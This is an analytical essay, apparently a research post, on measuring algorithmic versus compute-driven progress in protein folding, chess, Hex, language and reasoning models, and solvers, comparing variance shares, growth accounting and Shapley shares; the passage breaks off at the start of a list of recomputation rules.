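AlphaFold3 can produce different structures for the same protein, so users can apply more run-time compute by generating many candidates. The public server entry in CASP16 usually generated five. Liu and colleagues generated many more with the same network, which raised the average score of their first choice from 83.0 to 83.8. If they generated 100 times as many candidates, the gain is 0.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is within the range for Rosetta@home.

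The gain looks larger if each protein is scored by the best of its five submitted structures instead of the first choice. By that measure, the extra sampling raised the average from 84.0 to 87.0. But much of this comes from a single protein, T1226-D1, whose first choice scored 33.6 while another of the five scored 65.0. Choosing the better one would have raised the 12-protein average by 2.6 points, more than three times what the extra sampling added to first choices.

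The correct fold was rare among the candidates for T1226-D1, and all the selection methods that Liu and colleagues tested preferred a common but wrong one. Many leading groups in CASP16 also had trouble choosing. They ranked the best of their five submissions first only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance, although one group did so 30 times out of 74. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on structure prediction with fixed time budgets and found them barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

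CASP16 also tested selection on a larger scale. In one phase, the organisers gave every group about 8,000 ready-made structures for most targets. More than 60% of the leading groups improved, but they also had extra time to run AlphaFold3, so the improvement may not have come from the additional structures. For most targets, the best of the roughly 300 structures that groups submitted was better than the best of the 8,000.

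Better inputs can help more than additional samples. AlphaFold2 uses an alignment of related protein sequences, because residues that change together during evolution are often in contact. Liu and colleagues generated the same number of structures from each of several alignments. The average score was 79.0 with the default alignment and 83.1 with the best alternative. For the protein T1266-D1, aligning its two halves separately raised the score from 57.0 to at least 85.9. With the default alignment, AlphaFold2 kept producing the same wrong structure, so generating more candidates would probably not have helped.

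## Which compute is counted: training, run time, hardware speed or money spent

Studies of solvers and traditional chess engines count run-time compute on one affordable machine, so their compute factor measures how much faster such machines have become. Studies of image classifiers and language models count all training compute, which grew because chips improved and developers spent more. This difference alone can change the algorithmic share of progress from a minority to a large majority.

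### Faster machines or bigger budgets

Ho and colleagues set their 22,000-fold algorithmic gain for 2014 to 2023 against million-fold growth in training compute. The log share of algorithms is then

ln 22,000 / (ln 22,000 + ln 1,000,000) = 10.0 / (10.0 + 13.8) = 42%

A solver study would ask instead how much faster one machine became. If hardware speed doubles every two years, it grows 2^4.5-fold in nine years, or about 23-fold, and the share is

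10.0 / (10.0 + 3.1) = 76%

Errors in the inputs change the shares much less than the choice of which compute to count. Ho and colleagues assume that training compute doubled every six months, which gives 260,000-fold growth over nine years instead of million-fold growth, and a share of 44%. Replacing 22,000 with the 7,400 implied by their main estimate lowers the original two shares to 39% and 74%.

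Algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute is 42% for the largest training runs. For a developer with a constant budget, it is 76% if the price of compute halves every two years. Two other trends suggest that it does. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) tracks the cost of the largest models. If these models' compute doubles every six months and their cost every eight, compute per dollar doubles every 24 months, because 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24.

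For mixed-integer solvers, software gave a 50-fold gain and hardware a 20-fold gain, so algorithms account for 57% of the total gain on a log scale. Language models therefore rank below these solvers if their share is calculated from training compute and above them if it is calculated from hardware speed. Only the hardware-speed comparison uses the same measure for both fields.

Growth in training compute depends on both money and better parallelization. Hernandez and Brown split the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018 into Moore's law and a remainder that they call money and parallelization. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law accounts for a factor of 8, which leaves a factor of about 37,500. They keep money and parallelization together because a researcher needs both enough chips and a way to use them productively on one training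 run. Finding that way is a scientific problem, but progress on it is counted as an increase in compute.

Training cost in dollars reflects even more causes. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in a contest called DawnBench cut the cost of training an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold, in less than a year. In their own measurements, the number of operations needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold over about four years. Most of the saving must therefore have had other causes, such as cheaper cloud computing and better use of each chip.

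The choice of machine matters for chess too. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano warns against comparing an engine on a very expensive old machine with one on a cheap modern machine. According to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, an eight-core desktop evaluated positions about a tenth as fast as the special hardware in Deep Blue, which was about twenty years older. Comparing the two would give a hardware factor of 1/10. If software had become 1,000 times as efficient, its share of the total gain on a log scale would be 3/(3 − 1), or 150%. Hippke's test of Stockfish 3 and 13 avoids this problem by using processors from each period that cost less than $1,000.

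### Trading training for search in Hex

A 50-fold reduction in training compute and a 50-fold speedup at run time may not be equally valuable, so comparing a training multiplier in one field with a run-time speedup in another requires a conversion rate between the two kinds of compute. For image classifiers, the two kinds of efficiency improved at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the run-time compute needed to match AlexNet fell 18-fold in five years, halving about every 15 months, compared with 16 months for training compute.

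In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured such a rate with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. During training, a search looks ahead from each position to find better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns from those moves. The finished program can also search during play, so more compute at either stage makes it stronger.

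Jones used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and save 2,800 snapshots along the way.
2. Play the snapshots against each other, with 1,024 games per pair, and calculate Elo ratings. Perfect play has a rating of zero.
3. Vary the search on the 9 × 9 board from 1 to 512 nodes per move.
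4. For each rating, find the combinations of training and run-time compute that reach it.

Over the range where ratings rose steadily, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo, or let the program reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the run-time compute. These figures imply that ten times the run-time compute added about 425 Elo.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected to need much less compute at run time than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions that may arise.

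At this rate, a 50-fold run-time speedup is equivalent to a 28-fold saving in training compute, since 50^(1/1.18) is about 28 (1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15). The exchange is limited because a search must use at least one node. About 200 times the training compute would reduce a 512-node search to that minimum. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces a survey that puts the range of the exchange for this kind of search at about 40-fold in each direction. The range shrinks to almost nothing as play approaches perfection.

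The rate may differ even between similar games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that strength grows with training compute at similar rates in Connect Four and Pentago, but at a different rate in Jones's Hex data. Possible reasons include the type of game and the network design.

Log shares don't depend on the exchange rate if a study measures both factors in the same kind of compute. Converting run-time factors into training factors divides both logarithms by 1.18, so their ratio stays the same and the share for solvers would still be 57%. The exchange rate matters for comparing multipliers or halving times, and for algorithms that move compute between training and run time.

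### Chess engines with a trained evaluation

Stockfish's developers moved some of its compute into training in August 2020 by adding a neural network to evaluate positions. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo on one processor thread and 89 on eight. The network was trained on evaluations of millions of positions that the engine had searched to moderate depth. It could therefore immediately estimate part of what a search would find, so search during training replaced some of the search during play.

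Nodes are a poor unit for such comparisons because the network nearly halves the engine's speed. Lichess, a chess site that offers computer analysis, treats searching 2.25 million nodes with the network as taking the same time as searching 4 million without it. The difference is much larger for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. According to *Evolution of a Chess Fish*, Leela searches about 75,000 positions per second on hardware where Stockfish searches about 100 million, so Leela could match Stockfish with a thousandth of the nodes and still take about as long.

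Jones's exchange rate cannot show how much of Stockfish's speedup came from training. The hand-written evaluation involved no neural-network training, and going from none to some is an infinite factor. (Its development did use compute, because the developers tuned it by playing large numbers of test games.) A rough count of nodes is more useful:

- Suppose the training data consist of two billion positions, and the engine searched 10,000 nodes for each. That is 2 × 10¹³ nodes.
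- Lichess analyses a position with 2.25 million nodes. If the network makes the engine 8 times as fast for the same quality, it saves the time of about 16 million nodes per position.
- The data pay for themselves after about 1.3 million positions, or some 16,000 games.

A popular engine would soon play more games than that. The true training compute is probably higher for Stockfish 14, whose developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Stockfish with billions evaluated by Leela. Training a network on existing data takes only a couple of hours, so generating the data accounts for most of the compute. A full count would also include some of the extensive self-play used to train Leela. But even if generating the data took 1,000 times as much compute, the savings during play would offset it after 16 million games. For Stockfish, leaving out training compute therefore makes little difference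 to the compute per game, though it hides where part of the speedup came from.

*Measuring hardware overhang* warns that neural-network engines are less suited to slow hardware than traditional engines, so a test on a 1990s computer would show less benefit from training.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, use much more run-time compute in place of larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

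Longer answers use far more run-time compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to reasoning training and longer thinking. If the whole gain is equivalent to 10 times the training compute, each part is equivalent to a factor of about 3. Ignoring run-time compute therefore gives an estimate of 10 times for algorithmic progress, while holding answer length fixed gives about 3 times.

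Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, directly tested how the choice of compute measure affects results. They had one large model answer each question twice, with and without its reasoning mode. They then trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one kind of answer or the other and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

At equal size, the reasoning models scored higher in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters scored 55.4, compared with 53.6 for a plain model with 14 billion. But the plain models were usually as good or better when compute was equal. On general multiple-choice questions, a plain model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion after a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning was competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, which require writing an answer instead of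 choosing one, and for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

These training figures appear to cover only the last stage, fine-tuning. The original training of a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than twice as much compute as that of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same data, so including it could reverse the comparison again. Leaving it out doesn't affect the result at equal run-time compute.

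Some recent studies estimate how much run-time compute additional training can replace. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 111,300 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

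This seems close to Jones's factor of 15, but it counts tokens rather than operations. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 3.2 times as many operations. The saving in operations would then be about 4.5-fold.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing successive training stages of one model, which keeps the size fixed at 32 billion parameters. The later stages needed less run-time compute to answer the same number of questions correctly.

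Reinforcement learning compute substitutes for run-time compute at a much less favourable rate. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute improves results about as much as 100 times the run-time compute. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), calls the evidence thin because the charts have few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. In another study, a better training method more than doubled the rate of improvement.

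| Estimate | What grows tenfold | Run-time compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | AlphaZero training for Hex | 15× |
| Forethought | Pretraining of language models | 10–100× |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Training of language models | 14× in tokens, perhaps 4.5× in operations |
| Ord | Reinforcement learning only | 3× |

The second row comes from Ord's earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. In a later paper, Ord takes Jones's work to show that 100 times the training compute replaces about 1,000 times the run-time compute. But Jones's own rate is 15 times the run-time compute for each tenfold increase in training compute, which gives 15², or 225 times.

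Run-time compute does not replace training compute at a single rate in language models, even on one type of hardware. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models from the same release, one with 9 times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about 5 times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Scores also level off after a certain number of tokens, and beyond that point more run-time compute replaces no training.

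### Total cost and the number of uses

Adding up all the compute a system uses over its life avoids the need for an exchange rate:

total compute = T + n × r

T is training compute, n is the number of uses, and r is the run-time compute per use.

If a new system needs less compute for both training and running, the total saving lies between the two separate savings, however often the system is used. In Scher's comparison of two Qwen models, the newer one took one-eleventh of the training compute but generated seven times as many tokens per question. It uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, compared with the older model's 72 billion, so its run-time compute per question still fell about 3.4-fold. The total saving is therefore between about 3.4-fold and 11-fold.

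The number of uses can reverse the result if one kind of compute falls and the other rises. Suppose a plain language model takes T to train and would use R at run time over its whole life. There are two ways to reach a level of performance that requires ten times the training compute:

- Add reasoning training and write 20 times as many tokens. The total is 1.2T + 20R.
- Train a larger plain model. It costs 10T to train and about 3.2 times as much per token to run, for a total of 10T + 3.2R.

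Reasoning takes less compute than a larger model as long as R is less than about half of T. If reasoning takes 60 times as many tokens, the limit falls to about a sixth of T. Widely used models probably exceed both limits. Epoch AI's article on allocating compute cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. The article roughly estimates that a year at that rate takes about as much compute as training a model. Reasoning can still be the better choice, because users can save long reasoning for hard questions and developers may not have enough data to train the larger model.

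Developers who can choose how to divide their compute between training and run time have a reason to use similar amounts for each. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for run time. If a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in run-time compute, the company can use 10 units for each and reduce its total from 101 to 20. At Jones's rate, total compute is lowest when 54% goes to training and 46% to run time.

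If developers always rebalance in this way, the compute-equivalent gain no longer depends on the number of uses. At Jones's rate, an algorithm that makes training a times and run time b times as efficient reduces total compute by a factor of

a^0.54 × b^0.46

A tenfold saving in training alone then reduces total compute 3.5-fold, and a tenfold saving at run time alone reduces it 2.9-fold. The total still grows with the number of uses, but by the same factor for the old and new algorithms, so the gain stays the same. This calculation holds only while training compute can replace run-time compute at a steady rate. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, that range often spans a few orders of magnitude. The calculation also doesn't apply to traditional solvers, which have no training compute to trade against run time.

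Historical comparisons use the systems that developers built, which may suit very different numbers of uses. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of uses affects the best design. The study fitted scaling laws to 106 small language models that could make several attempts at each question, and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. With a fixed run-time budget, a smaller model can make more attempts. The best models were much smaller than the Chinchilla law recommends and trained on far more data.

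Such models look inefficient if a study counts only training compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking relative to the Chinchilla recommendation by about 42% per year. Developers appear to be using more compute in training so that models need less to run, so estimates based on training compute probably understate recent algorithmic progress.

Money spent can also cover both training and run time, but it reflects changes in price as well as compute. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold because each token from the newer model was more expensive.

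### Speedups from parallel hardware

A speedup from extra processor cores can count as progress in either hardware or software. In Hippke's chess test, the newer processor searched 8 times as many positions per second, but it had 16 cores and the older one had 4, so each core was only about twice as fast. An engine that could use only one core would have gained one doubling from hardware instead of three, and the algorithmic share would rise from 62% to about 83%.

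The 8-fold figure probably also overstates the benefit to a multicore engine. Cores that search the same tree duplicate some of each other's work, so searching 8 times as many positions per second helps less than having 8 times as much thinking time.

For language models, operations per second can be a misleading measure of hardware, because a chip that generates text often has to wait for data from memory. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a new hardware index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient over the same year, they would contribute 53% of the combined growth on a log scale using the 2.6-fold figure, and 42% using the 4.6-fold figure.

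## Three ways of dividing credit between compute and algorithms

After choosing which compute to count, an analyst still needs a rule for dividing the credit for progress. Published studies use three, and each answers a different question:

- A variance share is the R² of a regression of performance on compute. It measures how well a system's compute predicts its performance.
- Growth accounting multiplies the growth in compute by the performance that each unit of growth adds, then divides by the total improvement. It estimates how much of the improvement over a period came from compute.
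- A Shapley share compares two particular systems. It averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed between them.

### Compute and performance in four fields

Thompson and colleagues report the best-known variance shares, from regressions on historical records. Apart from protein structure prediction, they covered four fields:

- For chess, they used programs from 1957 to 2019. The earlier results come from games against humans, and those from 2006 onwards from the World Computer Chess Championship.
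- For Go, they estimated each program's rating from the rank of its human opponent and the number of handicap stones.
- For weather, they compared the error in US temperature forecasts with the power of the weather agency's supercomputers.
- For oil, they compared the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells with the power of BP's computers.

| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the compute | R² | Yearly growth in compute |
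|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% | 95% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 51% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | error smaller by 0.30 °F | 73% | 51% |
| Oil | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power, together with the algorithms needed to use it, accounts for at least half of all improvement in these fields. This conclusion wrongly treats R² as a share of progress.

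### Chess and Go by different methods

Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo per year. Their compute grew by 38% per year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase, because 10^0.14 is 1.38. There are three ways to calculate compute's share from these data:

1. The variance share is 88%.
2. Growth accounting with the regression slope gives 242 × 0.14, or about 34 Elo per year from compute. That is 90% of the total.
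3. Growth accounting with a different slope gives 35%. The first-difference slope, from regressing changes in rating on changes in compute, is only 93 Elo per tenfold increase, and 93 × 0.14 is 13 Elo per year.

The first two methods happen to agree in chess but not in Go, where the variance share is 49% and growth accounting gives 85% (246 × 0.29, or 71 of the 84 Elo gained per year). With the first-difference slope of 209 Elo, growth accounting gives 72%.

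The Go figures mix two periods, because the trend of 84 Elo per year starts in the 1970s and the compute data start in 1990. If programs improved by 100 Elo per year after 1990, compute's share would be 71% instead of 85%.

Weather forecasts show the same pattern as chess. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Growth accounting attributes 95% of this improvement to compute using the regression slope and 62% using the first-difference slope. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the first-difference slopes are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

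### What changes a variance share

R² falls when the points scatter more widely around the line, whatever the cause. Go programs' ratings deviate from their fitted line by about 396 Elo on average, and chess programs' by 180. Some of the extra scatter in Go probably comes from the way Thompson and colleagues inferred ratings from handicap games. Errors in those ratings lower the share of variance attributed to compute, even if they have nothing to do with algorithms.

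R² also depends on how widely compute varies in the sample. If the chess programs had covered half as wide a range of compute on a log scale, with the same slope and scatter, compute would account for a quarter as much variance, and R² would fall from 88% to 65%. A study of one decade will therefore tend to find a lower R² than a study of six decades, even if compute drives progress equally in both.

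The results also depend on the scale of the metric. When Thompson and colleagues repeated their regressions with the logarithm of each performance measure, R² rose from 49% to 63% for Go and fell from 88% to 80% for chess. The logarithm of an Elo rating has no clear meaning, because the Elo scale has no natural zero.

### Why a historical slope can't separate the two

Growth accounting, a method from economics, measures the effect of each input by its elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines elasticity as the percentage change in output caused by a one-percent change in an input, with all other inputs fixed. The slopes from the historical regressions don't meet this condition, because algorithms improved while compute grew.

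The chess data show how serious the problem is. Compute and time rose together so closely that programs with ten times the compute came an average of 6.3 years later. If algorithms added a steady number of Elo points per year, the regression on compute alone would attribute 6.3 years of algorithmic progress to every tenfold increase in compute:

regression slope = Elo from ten times the compute + 6.3 × Elo per year from algorithms

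Each row below describes a possible history in which programs gain 37.6 Elo per year in total.

| Elo from ten times the compute | Elo per year from algorithms | Compute's true share | Slope the regression would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6 | 0% | 236 |
| 93 | 24.6 | 35% | 248 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 74% | 260 |
| 269 | 0 | 100% | 269 |

The actual slope is 242, with a standard error of 16, which puts it within two standard errors of the value in every row. Even if faster computers had added nothing, the regression would have given almost the same slope, and growth accounting would have attributed about 88% of the progress to compute. The calculation assumes that both regressions include the same programs. This is only roughly true, but a small difference in the sample would not make the method reliable.

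First differences reduce this problem by removing the common trend, but they tend to make the slope too low for two reasons. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test measures only immediate effects, and programmers may need time to make full use of a new machine. Errors in the compute figures also matter more, because the change between two programs is small compared with the whole historical range. Omitted algorithmic progress, by contrast, tends to make the ordinary slope too high.

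The first-difference regression behind the chess estimate of 93 must use different data from the main regression. Taking differences between 31 programs should leave 30 observations, but this regression has 82. Its typical error is 1,767 Elo, about ten times the main regression's, and differences between points that lie within about 180 Elo of a line can't be that scattered. The slope also has a standard error of 55 Elo, so it is consistent with any share for compute from zero to about 75%.

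In oil exploration, a regression can't reliably separate the effect of compute from a time trend, because compute grew so steadily. The estimates for BP are that ten times the compute raises the success rate by 43 percentage points, while harder drilling lowers it by 14 points per year as companies use up the easier sites. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. Taken literally, this growth raised the success rate by 228 points and harder drilling lowered it by 294, but a success rate can't change by more than 100 points. Both estimates could be much larger or smaller and fit the data about as well, as long as the two effects still offset each other.

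The R² of 85% for oil also covers only the variation left after removing the time trend. It comes from a single company, because Thompson and colleagues had too little data for ExxonMobil and Total and didn't trust the figures for Chevron, whose success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next.

### The argument from engineering tests

Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineering tests rather than on these regressions. For example, the US weather agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to find out whether a computer twice as fast would improve its forecasts. Such results help justify funding a new machine. Thompson and colleagues also argue that organizations probably wouldn't have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for computers that didn't help. They make a partial exception for chess after 1997, when developers began to use cheaper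 machines.

These arguments are convincing evidence that compute helps, but not that it helps as much as the historical slope implies. In the protein test with a fixed method, compute helped far less than that.

For chess, the experimental evidence is closer to the regression. The team behind Deep Blue expected a machine ten times as fast to gain about 200 Elo. In Hippke's test, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo from eight times the compute, or about 209 per tenfold increase. If 200 Elo held throughout the period, compute would account for 74% of the progress since 1957. This is probably the best chess estimate, but the gain from extra compute varies with the engine and its speed, and both Elo figures come from machines built long after 1957.

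### One regression, two different shares

A study of language models by Mertens and colleagues shows that variance shares and growth accounting can differ greatly even when they use the same regression. Among the 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores, while field-wide algorithmic progress accounts for only 3 to 10%, depending on which models are included. Most of the rest comes from differences between developers and between individual models.

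The regression can also explain the rise in the top score from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which was 2.5 on the log-odds scale.

| Source | Change in log-odds | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | 116% |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 | 28% |
| Differences between developers | +0.3 | 12% |
| Differences between individual models | −1.3 | −52% |

Compute's share is above 100% because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date. (The shares add up to 104% because of rounding.)

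Shared progress explains little of the variance partly because it benefits all models from the same period equally, so it can't account for differences between them, however much it improved them all. If we count only compute and shared progress, algorithms contributed 0.7 of 3.6, or 19% of the growth at the frontier.

Growth accounting doesn't give meaningful shares when performance hardly changes. Mertens and colleagues also compared the first model to score 15% with the smallest later model to reach that score. Less compute lowered the log-odds by 1.4, shared progress raised them by 0.7, and better techniques at the later model's developer raised them by 0.8. The total change was 0.1, so compute's share would be −1,400%. For such a pair, the saving in compute is a more useful measure than any share.

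Their estimate that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance divides up the level of a model's score rather than the improvement from one model to the next. A level has to be measured from a starting point, and neither log-odds nor the logarithm of compute has a natural one, so this percentage is hard to compare with the others.

### Shapley shares for two factors

When better algorithms and more compute interact, the credit each receives depends on which changes first. Let f(A, C) be performance with algorithms A and compute C, with 0 for the old version and 1 for the new. The Shapley contribution of algorithms is

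½ × [f(A₁, C₀) − f(A₀, C₀)] + ½ × [f(A₁, C₁) − f(A₀, C₁)]

The first bracket is the gain from new algorithms if they arrive before the new compute, and the second is the gain if they arrive after it. Swapping the roles of A and C gives compute's contribution. The two contributions always add up to the total improvement.

Fichte and colleagues' test of SAT solvers provides all four values. New solvers add 37 solved problems if they are counted before new hardware and 74 if they are counted after it. The average is 55.5 of the 111 additional problems, so the Shapley share of software is 50%. Without averaging, the share would be 33% or 67%, depending on the order.

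For language models, suppose the reducible loss starts at 1 and is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.05. Suppose also that compute grows a million-fold and algorithms improve 22,000-fold, the gain Ho and colleagues extrapolated for 2014 to 2023.

1. More compute alone lowers the loss to 1,000,000^(−0.05), or 0.501.
2. Better algorithms alone lower it to 22,000^(−0.05), or 0.607.
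3. Both together lower it to 0.501 × 0.607, or 0.304, a total fall of 0.696.
4. If algorithms come first, they lower the loss by 0.393, which is 57% of the total.
5. If they come second, they lower it from 0.501 to 0.304, which is 28% of the total.
6. The average is 0.295, so the Shapley share of algorithms is 42%.

The log share for the same figures is also 42%. This match is approximate for the raw loss but exact for its logarithm. On the log scale, the algorithmic gain lowers the result by 0.05 × ln 22,000 in either order, so averaging over the orders changes nothing. On the raw scale, the factor that comes first gets more credit because more loss remains to remove. Each factor comes first in half of the orders, so averaging cancels most of this advantage.

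The cancellation is less complete when either factor could remove nearly all the loss by itself. With an exponent of −0.5 instead of −0.05, algorithms alone would remove 99.3% of the loss and compute alone 99.9%. The Shapley share of algorithms would be 50%, although their log share would still be 42%. Shapley shares therefore approach an equal split near a performance ceiling, even if one factor grew much more than the other.

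### Published shares for vision and language

Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted formula to calculate Shapley shares for 11 pairs of image classifiers, averaging over the six possible orders of three factors (algorithms, compute and data). Ho and colleagues did the same for 12 pairs of language models, with separate factors for model size, data and how efficiently models use each. The table below adds their two efficiency factors together as "algorithms".

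| Field | Earlier system | Later system | Algorithms | Compute and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% |
| Vision | AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 58% |
| Vision | ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 70% |
| Vision | ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 75% |
| Language | Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 41% | 59% |
| Language | Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 19% | 81% |
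| Language | LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 11% | 89% |
| Language | Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 5% | 95% |

The rows include the highest and lowest algorithmic shares in each field. The shares range from 25 to 71% in vision and from 5 to 41% in language. Ho and colleagues summarize the language range as 5 to 40%.

Changing the metric makes little difference. When Erdil and Besiroglu used log-odds instead of accuracy, the algorithmic share of each pair changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, whereas the highest and lowest shares are 46 points apart. This is because, as in the example with loss, a different scale mainly changes how much credit goes to the factor that comes first, and the averaging removes most of that change.

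Choosing a different pair of systems changes the quantities themselves. Both formulas assume that algorithms improve at a constant yearly rate, so the algorithmic gain depends largely on the dates of the two systems, while compute can grow by almost any amount between them. In the vision formula, three years of algorithmic progress add 0.477 to the compute term. Using ten times the compute adds 0.355, and using 1,000 times adds 1.064. For two classifiers released three years apart, algorithms therefore account for 57% of the increase in this term if compute grew tenfold and 31% if it grew 1,000-fold.

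The table follows this pattern. ResNeXt-101 used no more training data than AlexNet, so all the improvement had to come from algorithms and compute. In the language pair with the lowest algorithmic share, the second model was released about a year after the first, was much larger, and was trained on far more data.

One pair of networks therefore cannot represent a whole field. Epoch AI summarizes the vision results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data, which is close to the results for pairs that run from AlexNet to the newest networks. For pairs that start with ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101, the algorithmic share is only 25 to 35%, and the data share is 21 to 28%.

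The same sensitivity appears in growth accounting. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without proprietary models whose size and training data they knew only from outside estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which used much less compute than GPT-4.5. With DeepSeek-V3 as the endpoint, shared algorithmic progress accounts for 32% of the combined contribution of compute and shared algorithmic progress, instead of 19%, although the estimated algorithmic gain is the same.

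In both vision and language, the algorithmic share is lower for later pairs. Ho and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that developers began to increase compute faster, rather than that algorithms improved more slowly. They tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress changed after various dates and found no clear slowdown after the Transformer appeared.

### What averaging can't fix

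The SAT test measured all four combinations of old and new solvers and hardware. For image classifiers and language models, some combinations never existed. Nobody trained a 2012 design with the compute of a 2022 model, so its performance has to be estimated from the formula. If the formula is wrong, averaging over the orders does not correct the error.

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and Transformers show how much the order can matter. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a Transformer with 10¹⁸, which is somewhat beyond the range of their experiments. Measured by the logarithm of the reducible loss, the new design accounts for 30% of the improvement if it is introduced before the extra compute and 50% if it is introduced after. The Shapley share, which averages the two, is 40%.

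A formula with a constant gain would give the algorithm the same share of credit in every order, but that share would depend on where the analyst measured the gain. At the LSTM's original budget, the Transformer is 7 times as efficient, which gives a share of 30%. At the Transformer's final budget, it is about 90 times as efficient, which gives 50%. The orders would agree because the formula assumes a constant gain, and their agreement would hide the real uncertainty in the share.

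Dividing credit among individual algorithmic changes raises a similar problem. An ablation measures a component's contribution when it is added last, but a Shapley share also requires its contribution at every earlier position. With five components, this requires testing 32 combinations, and each additional component doubles that number.

Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few combinations. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as their LSTM, but they measured a factor of 7.9. For their historical breakdown, they shrank the logarithms of the smaller gains in proportion until the total matched the experiments. This assumes that the overlap affects each component in proportion to its size. A full Shapley calculation could divide the credit differently.

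When two improvements work only together, a Shapley share can also be a poor guide to what would happen if progress in one of them stopped. In the SAT test, 37 of the additional problems needed both a new solver and a new computer, and the Shapley calculation credits half of them to each. If all the additional problems had needed both, each factor would get a 50% share, but losing either one would remove the whole improvement.

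In computer Go, a better algorithm and more compute arrived together. Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations, greatly improved Go programs from 2006 onwards and works well on parallel machines. In 2008, MoGo's developers ran it on supercomputers. Similarly, Ho and colleagues suggest that their estimate for the Transformer may be too low if the design also let developers use much more compute productively. In such cases, the extra compute would have achieved less without the new algorithm, and developers might not have bought it.

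## The cases recomputed with the same choices

Published estimates of the algorithmic share differ partly because some fields depend more on better algorithms, and partly because the studies made different choices. A common procedure removes the second cause. The one applied here has five rules:

1. Measure algorithmic progress as a fixed-performance saving.
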